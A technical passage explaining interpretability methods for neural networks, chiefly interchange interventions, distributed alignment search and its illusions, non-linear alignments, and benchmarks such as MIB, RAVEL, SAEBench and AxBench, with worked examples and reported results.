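Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and we think it uses the method taught at school. With a₁ and a₀ for the tens and units digits of the first number, and b₁ and b₀ for those of the second, the algorithm is

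s = a₀ + b₀

c = 1 if s ≥ 10, otherwise 0

answer = 10(a₁ + b₁ + c) + (s mod 10)

We suspect that a hidden feature h holds the carry, c. The base is 27 + 15, where the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The source is 31 + 46, where the carry is 0 and the answer is 77. If we run the algorithm on the base but use the source's carry, the answer becomes 10(2 + 1 + 0) + 2 = 32. The target is therefore 32, although this is the wrong answer to 27 + 15.

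We then transplant h in the network and read its answer.

| Network's answer | What would explain it |
|---|---|
| 32 | h holds the carry |
| 42 | The network doesn't use h |
| 37 | h holds the sum of the units digits, s |
| 77 | h holds the whole answer |

One pair of sums is not enough to decide between these explanations. The next table gives the results over many sums for three possible features, assuming that every digit is equally likely and that the network otherwise adds perfectly.

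| What h holds | Answers changed by zero ablation | IIA on random pairs | IIA on pairs with different carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carry | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| The sum of the units digits | 99% | 10% | 7% |
| Nothing the network uses | 0% | 51% | 0% |

An ablation would give the second feature the highest score. The network does depend on this feature, but it is the units sum rather than a carry. The interchange test reveals this because the transplanted feature has to produce the particular wrong answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Transplanting the units sum also changes the last digit, so the network gives a different answer.

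The third feature scores 51% on random pairs because the carry is the same for both inputs in about half of them. For those pairs, the algorithm predicts no change, so an unused feature passes. Researchers should therefore test pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change, or report what an unused feature would score.

### Learning where a variable is

A variable may be spread over several neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons mix the inputs:

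h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If we transplant the first input's value in the algorithm, both inputs are 1 and the algorithm outputs "true". Transplanting the neuron h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". But transplanting the component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the network outputs "true". The network represents the first input separately, but along a direction that involves both neurons.

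Geiger and colleagues' method for finding such directions is distributed alignment search (DAS). It learns a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one, and patches only the part of the activation that lies along them:

h ← h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The network's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the cross-entropy loss between the patched network's output and the algorithm's answer.

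In one experiment, a small network received four items and had to judge whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results.

A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another also reached an IIA of 100%. The sentences differed in one word, and the algorithm's variable recorded whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues could split the learned subspace into separate representations of the two words. The model had stored the information needed to determine the relation, but may not yet have computed it. Even when IIA is perfect, the variable's name can therefore misdescribe what the subspace represents.

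### Training on the score

DAS trains an alignment to match the algorithm's predictions, and researchers then cite the match as evidence for the algorithm. Testing on new pairs shows whether the alignment has merely memorised the training pairs. But it doesn't correct for the method's bias towards directions with large effects, because those effects can be just as large on new pairs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured this preference by comparing each learned direction with a patch that copies the whole activation vector. Copying everything involves no learning, so its effect comes from the network alone. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and w the gradient of the readout. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length one has the effect

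effect of d ≈ (w·d)(Δ·d)

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying everything. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the whole effect is 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole just because it leaves out a direction with a negative effect, so a larger effect doesn't mean that the part represents the variable more cleanly.

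Copying the entire last activation before the output has exactly the same effect as changing the input. DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. On the test prompts of one set of factual questions, its effect was still larger in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could have a larger effect than the entire activation.

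When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, the directions it found typically had an effect within 3% of that target. The excess therefore came mostly from the training objective. The close match isn't evidence that the new directions are the right ones, because they were trained to have an effect of that size.

IIA often doesn't show the excess because it measures only which answer scores highest. A more serious problem for IIA is that a direction can change the output at a site where the network's own activations have no effect. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 sites where a DAS direction changed the output but copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, though most of these changes were small.

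### Patches that work through dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* explains how a learned direction can have an effect that the network's own activations lack. Its example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The neuron h₃ carries the number. The neuron h₁ is disconnected, so it has no effect on the output. The output depends on h₂, but h₂ is dormant because it is zero on every input. If we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the hidden neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if we had patched h₃. The difference in h₁ determines the size of the patch, and the patch changes the output through h₂.

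The study found a similar case in GPT-2 small when the model had to choose the right name. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name came first in the sentence. Patching this information from a sentence with the names in the other order should make the model prefer the wrong name. In the table, a reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

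| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The researchers concluded that the direction in the MLP layer was an illusion and the one in the residual stream was genuine.

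Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that an IIA of 4.2% would normally count as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov et al. had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that halves the logit difference can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

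Wu and colleagues also object to testing a direction by removing its disconnected part. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part too. In the three-neuron network, even h₃ fails their version of the test. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

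After this calculation, the remaining vector has length 0.45. If we rescale it to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again, although a footnote in the reply suggests that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the illusory direction also has its full effect after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, and Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable.

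The comparison with the whole layer is better evidence of an illusion. Copying the entire MLP activation carries over everything the layer would contribute if the names were in the other order, and this didn't push the model towards the wrong name. The learned direction can still be useful for controlling the model, but it has an effect on these sentences that the layer as a whole doesn't have.

### Several algorithms for one network

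Even a perfect IIA may not single out one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. Two algorithms that compute XOR through different intermediate steps both fitted the network perfectly, with 159 different perfect alignments between them.

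The number of perfect alignments grew quickly with the size of the network. The median was 8 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of alignments but didn't make the explanation unique.

XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are at most 16 combinations of base and source on which to test an algorithm's variable. A wrong algorithm has more chances to fail on a task with more inputs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might disappear in larger models, but argue that somebody would have to show this.

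If the aim is to predict or control a network, any algorithm that allows this may be good enough, even if others do equally well. But a high IIA for one algorithm is not enough to show that the network uses that algorithm and not another. The researcher also has to test the alternatives, on interventions where their predictions differ.

### Alignments that can fit anything

DAS looks for variables along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. The proof makes five assumptions:

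1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every possible output can be reached from some activation in every layer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain the problem. If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex alignment can perform the computation attributed to the network by recovering the input, working out the algorithm's answer, and choosing an activation that makes the network give that answer.

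Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens by using a second neural network as the alignment. On the task of choosing the right name, they reached an IIA of 100% in Pythia language models with random weights. They also found good alignments in trained models too small to have learned the task. When they used linear alignments instead, the IIA in a model with 410 million parameters rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, and was close to 100% only at the end.

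One defence is therefore to allow only linear alignments, which assumes that the network represents its variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But they cite small recurrent networks with non-linear representations, so a linear search could miss a variable that the network really represents. Linear alignments can also learn part of a task themselves, since Sutter and colleagues sometimes measured an IIA above the network's own accuracy.

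A second defence is to test the alignment on inputs that differ from the training inputs in some important way. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible alignments on names that had not appeared in training, the IIA was low. Their theorem guarantees only that a perfect alignment exists, not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs.

A third defence is to test rival algorithms with the same alignments. On the task of comparing two pairs of items, even the flexible alignments stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item and computes the answer from that copy. Further tests suggested that a larger alignment network could have fitted this algorithm too. A comparison between algorithms is therefore informative only for a stated type and size of alignment.

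### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) used linear alignments to test rival hypotheses about how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so the model might move six steps around the circle from August. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

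For each of four tasks (months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition), Feucht and colleagues made 4,096 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly. They trained DAS on 3,584 pairs and tested it on the other 512, using subspaces of at most 16 dimensions. The table gives the IIA in layer 18, measured just before the MLP for the starting point and the number added, and just after it for the result.

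| Task | Starting point | Number added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

This suggests that the MLP in layer 18 combines the two numbers, although the evidence is weaker for ordinary addition. The scores for the cyclic tasks are probably somewhat too high, because the test pairs must have reused many questions from training and because Feucht and colleagues used the test score to choose the number of dimensions. There were only 288 possible questions about months, and the model answered 65.3% of them correctly, so fewer than 200 questions supplied all 4,096 pairs.

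Their next experiment is more convincing because DAS had not been trained for it. They patched the result from one task into another, using the subspaces they had learned separately for each task. If the model adds ordinary numbers, patching from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching. Across the three cyclic tasks, patching from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

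Patching from month questions into addition questions tests the circle hypothesis more directly. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, March, but the patched model gave different numbers for questions with these two sums. It gave the predicted sum, or exactly 100 more, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Even for questions that the model normally got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In these cases, the model seems to have added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

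The results for weekdays are less clear. Feucht and colleagues expected Monday to count as 1, but the patching results fitted much better if it counted as 5. They adopted this numbering after seeing the results of patching from weekdays into addition, so only the patches in the other direction tested it. In a separate steering experiment, counting Saturday as 0 fitted best. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

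They also looked for the neurons that do the adding, by selecting those in layer 18 whose output weights overlap most with the learned subspace for sums. Only 28 neurons passed their threshold, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. They selected the neurons by their weights, not by their effect on accuracy, so the ablation could have shown that these neurons mattered little for addition.

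## What the benchmarks test and what they have found

The experiments described so far used different tasks, models and readouts, so their results rarely show which method is better. Benchmarks fix these choices and the target in advance, but the target differs greatly from one benchmark to another.

Some benchmarks use networks with a known mechanism. Tracr compiles human-written programs into transformer weights, and InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to carry out chosen circuits. MIB, the source of the CPR and CMD scores, mostly uses ordinary language models. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. RAVEL tests whether a method can separate attributes of the same thing, such as a city's country and its language. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders, and AxBench scores methods for steering a model towards a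 concept.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Target | Singly or jointly | Source of the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | A proposed circuit | Match with the known circuit | Jointly | A program compiled into the weights |
| InterpBench | A ranking of connections | Match with the known circuit | Each connection separately | A circuit trained into the network |
| MIB, circuits | Circuits of ten sizes | Lead of the correct answer, relative to the full model's lead | Jointly | Answer key and full model |
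| MIB, variables | Features aligned with a variable | Answer that the algorithm predicts | Jointly, one variable at a time | A hypothesised algorithm |
| RAVEL | Features for one attribute | That attribute changes and others don't | Jointly, one attribute at a time | Facts about the city |
| SAEBench, interpretability | One SAE latent | Whether the latent is active | Singly, with no intervention | The latent's recorded activity |
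| AxBench | One latent or direction | Rating of the steered text | Singly | A language model acting as judge |

### Finding circuits

Tracr compiled the tiny transformer described earlier, which outputs the share of letters that are "x". Compiled networks have a reliable answer key, but their weights look nothing like trained ones. InterpBench's networks are more realistic because they are trained by gradient descent. The training rewards chosen parts for behaving like chosen variables and discourages the rest of the network from affecting the output. Backup parts are therefore unlikely, so single-feature scores should work better in these networks than in a language model whose other parts compensate when one is disabled.

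Mueller and colleagues trained a network of this kind to choose the right name and included it in MIB. They used AUROC to measure how well each method's ranking separated the connections in the known circuit from the others. AUROC is the probability that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

The rest of MIB uses four models, from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are choosing a name, adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. The colour questions state the answer in the prompt, so they test only whether the model can pick the right letter. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark compares each proposed circuit with the full model.

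| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, names, CMD | Qwen 0.5B, names, CMD | Qwen 0.5B, colours, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
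| EAP-IG, varying each layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Similarity of vectors, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

(A high AUROC is good, and so is a low CMD.)

EAP-IG with a varied input had the best average on both CPR and CMD, with the other gradient methods and the learned mask close behind. Exact patching measures the true effect of each connection, so its poor results on Qwen are surprising. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and that the effects of individual connections may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. But the learned mask does consider connections together, and it wasn't the best method either.

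Methods rank differently on recovering the known circuit than on CMD. EAP with mean ablation was among the best at recovering the known circuit but did much worse than most other methods at matching GPT-2 on the same task. One reason is that MIB ablates with values from another input when it tests every circuit, which gives an advantage to methods that search with the same ablation. The AUROC figures come from one network, and random rankings scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so AUROC differences of a few hundredths mean little.

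In 2025 the interpretability workshop BlackboxNLP invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, with no clear winner. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a learned mask. On GPT-2's name task, this method had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but both had a CMD of 0.03. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign when it resampled the training data. Its CMD was among the best for most of the task and model combinations it entered, but on colour questions in Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. A third method scored whole paths through the network. Its CMD on the name task was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen.

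### A much higher score on the leaderboard

In September 2026, the mask-learning method of Arora and colleagues led MIB's official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Most of this lead comes from circuits whose outputs favor the right answer much more strongly than the full model's do.

For this reason, Arora and colleagues also report compactness, the accuracy-based score described earlier, which gives more weight to small circuits. The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. These are averages over the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, for circuits made of connections:

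| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Arora and colleagues, all circuit sizes equally likely in training | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Arora and colleagues, more training on small circuits | 6.29 | 0.92 |

The version with the highest CPR was worse than EAP-IG at preserving the answer in small circuits. Training more on small circuits almost removed this difference. A researcher who wants the smallest circuit that gives the model's answer therefore gains little from the new method here, even though its CPR is four times as high.

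Scores for a single task can also vary with the random seed. When Arora and colleagues trained their method on whole components with three seeds, CPR on the harder science questions in Llama averaged 2.50, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Averaged over all twelve combinations, the standard deviation was only 0.04.

They also extended the benchmark with four tasks on matching verbs to their subjects and four arithmetic tasks, all in Llama. These tasks score smaller parts of the network, MLP neurons and SAE latents at each token. With integrated gradients, average compactness over the eight tasks was 0.60 for neurons and 0.57 for latents. With their own method, average CPR was 6.2 for neurons and 5.8 for latents. The comparison is rough because 1% of the latents isn't the same number of units as 1% of the neurons, but it gives no sign that latents make better circuits.

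One head in the published circuit for GPT-2's name task illustrates why joint scoring can matter. The mask-learning methods ranked it highly, while integrated gradients and direct interventions on single components ranked it among the lowest. Backup heads, which are well documented in this circuit, could explain the difference, but Arora and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

### Finding variables

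MIB's second track uses interchange interventions. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the correct answer is fourth in the base question, labeled D, and third in the source question, labeled F. Patching the position should make the model answer C, the third letter in the base question, while patching the letter should make it answer F. Both are wrong answers to the base question, so a method can't score well just by preserving the model's accuracy.

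This track also includes RAVEL. If we patch the continent from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. Half of the prompts ask about the patched attribute and half about another, so a feature that the model ignores will score about 50%.

The next table gives the share of correct predictions in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Unlike DAS, the two mask methods use the algorithm's predictions only to choose among existing neurons or latents.

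| Method | Answer position, easy science questions | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over SAE latents | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the best average in almost every comparison, as expected, since it is the only method that shapes its features to fit the hypothesis. SAE latents were not better than ordinary neurons. Mueller and colleagues used published SAEs, and better ones might change this result. Choosing among many thousands of latents may also require more data than some tasks provide. The gap was small on RAVEL, which has 100,000 training examples, and larger on the easy science questions, which have 2,251. But latents were nine points behind on addition, which has 34,400 examples, so a lack of data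 can't be the whole explanation.

These results concern variables that researchers named in advance. The track doesn't test how well SAEs find features that nobody thought to look for, though many researchers use them for that.

A low score doesn't always mean that a method is poor. The carry was hard to find in Llama, and in Gemma 2 2B every method averaged between 29% and 33%. The carry differs between the two inputs in about three quarters of the test pairs for this variable, so a feature that the model ignores should score about 25%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable or may represent it non-linearly. Feucht and colleagues' later finding that Llama represents the whole sum supports the first explanation.

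In the shared task, one team improved on DAS by adding non-linear functions during training. The simpler of its two versions raised the average score on RAVEL in Llama from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. It didn't help with the carry, where it scored 53%. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method can find variables that the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues demonstrated. Using the non-linear functions only during training may reduce this risk, but the gains still need to be checked on inputs unlike the training data.

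### Scoring single latents and steering with them

For SAEBench's interpretability score, a language model describes a latent, then uses that description to predict whether the latent will be active on new texts. The score is the share of predictions that are correct. It doesn't measure the latent's effect on the output of the model under study, so a latent can score perfectly without affecting that output.

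AxBench instead adds a direction to the model's activations while it answers an instruction. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it expresses the intended concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2 for the concept and 1 on each of the other ratings scores 1.2. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so making the model repeat one word about the concept scores zero. In AxBench's published results, SAE latents performed poorly compared with simple steering methods.

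Part of the reason may be that researchers chose the latents by what activates them, although, as noted earlier, choosing them by their effect on the output works much better. Wang and colleagues, who compared interpretability with steering, developed a new way of doing this. They amplify one latent and measure the change in

Cₖ = −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ

where the sum runs over the k most likely next tokens. They then prefer the latents with the largest change in either direction. For example, if the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, C₂ is 1.06. If amplifying a latent changes these to 0.9 and 0.05, C₂ rises to 1.55. (Wang and colleagues describe a lower value as greater confidence, but in this example the value rises as the prediction becomes more certain. This doesn't affect their ranking, which ignores the sign.)

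Latents chosen this way had steering scores 52.5% higher, on average, than latents chosen by the output score from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Wang and colleagues divided the ranked latents into tiers, tested their steering and kept the best tier for each SAE, so some of this gain may come from picking the best of several results. Both studies support choosing latents by their effect on the output. This doesn't require labels or a description of the latent, but a large change in the next-token probabilities doesn't show which concept the latent will promote, so researchers still have to read the steered text.

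### Where the answer key and the model would disagree

MIB mostly avoids inputs on which the model is wrong. The variable track drops every example where the model answers the base input or any of its counterfactual versions incorrectly. Gemma gets 79% of the easy science questions right, but only 55% when the answers are reordered and labeled with random letters, so at most 55% of the questions can remain. For circuits, the benchmark concentrates on model-task combinations with at least 75% accuracy.

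This makes sense when testing an algorithm that always gives the right answer, since such an algorithm can't explain the model's mistakes. But it also means a target based on the true answer will usually be the same as one based on the model's own answer.

The published accuracies show how far apart the two could be. Suppose a feature always adds 1 to the logit lead of the model's preferred answer over its main rival, and whenever the model is wrong, the rival is the correct answer. The average effect on the lead of the model's own answer is 1. With an accuracy of p, the average effect on the lead of the correct answer is

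p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

| Model and task | Accuracy | Effect measured on the model's answer | Effect measured on the correct answer | In MIB's circuit track? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, easy science questions | 93% | 1 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder science questions | 79% | 1 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B, harder science questions | 59% | 1 | 0.18 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, addition | 37% | 1 | −0.26 | No |

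On addition problems, a feature that always strengthens Qwen's own answer would look harmful. Real features won't follow this pattern exactly, because a wrong answer may compete with several others. Mueller and colleagues left out Qwen on addition because it writes each digit as a separate token, but its accuracy on these problems is also well below 75%.

Accuracy depends on which answers are allowed. On the name task, when Llama can produce any token, it writes the right name in 71% of cases and a token that is neither name in the other 29%. If we compare only the two names in the sentence, the right one has the higher logit in 100% of cases, so the logit difference between them doesn't show how often the model writes something else.

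The existing data would be enough to compare the two targets directly. Gemma gets about 250 of the 1,188 easy science questions in the public test set wrong, and about 240 of the 586 harder ones. Researchers could score circuits on the questions it gets wrong, first against the correct answer and then against Gemma's own answer, and check whether the same methods score best both times. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the variable track to explain failures.

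### Small models and short answers

The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters, and nearly every task ends with a single short answer. Many of the language models in use in 2026 are far larger and spend thousands of tokens on a problem. A method that works on the benchmark may be too slow for these models or may miss mechanisms that operate over many steps. Even at the benchmark's scale, Mueller and colleagues couldn't run their learned mask on the larger models because it needed too much memory, and they left out any method that took more than a week. The test sets can also be small. Each of the colour task's test sets has 50 questions, so one question changes accuracy by two percentage points.

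There is some evidence that the results apply beyond a single task. Arora and colleagues ranked Llama's components on one task and used the ranking to build circuits for another, and this worked well for several pairs of tasks. The same two attention heads ranked highly for subtraction, addition and questions about months. But these tasks are all forms of arithmetic in the same model, so the results are weak evidence about whether a method that does well on MIB will also work on a different kind of task.
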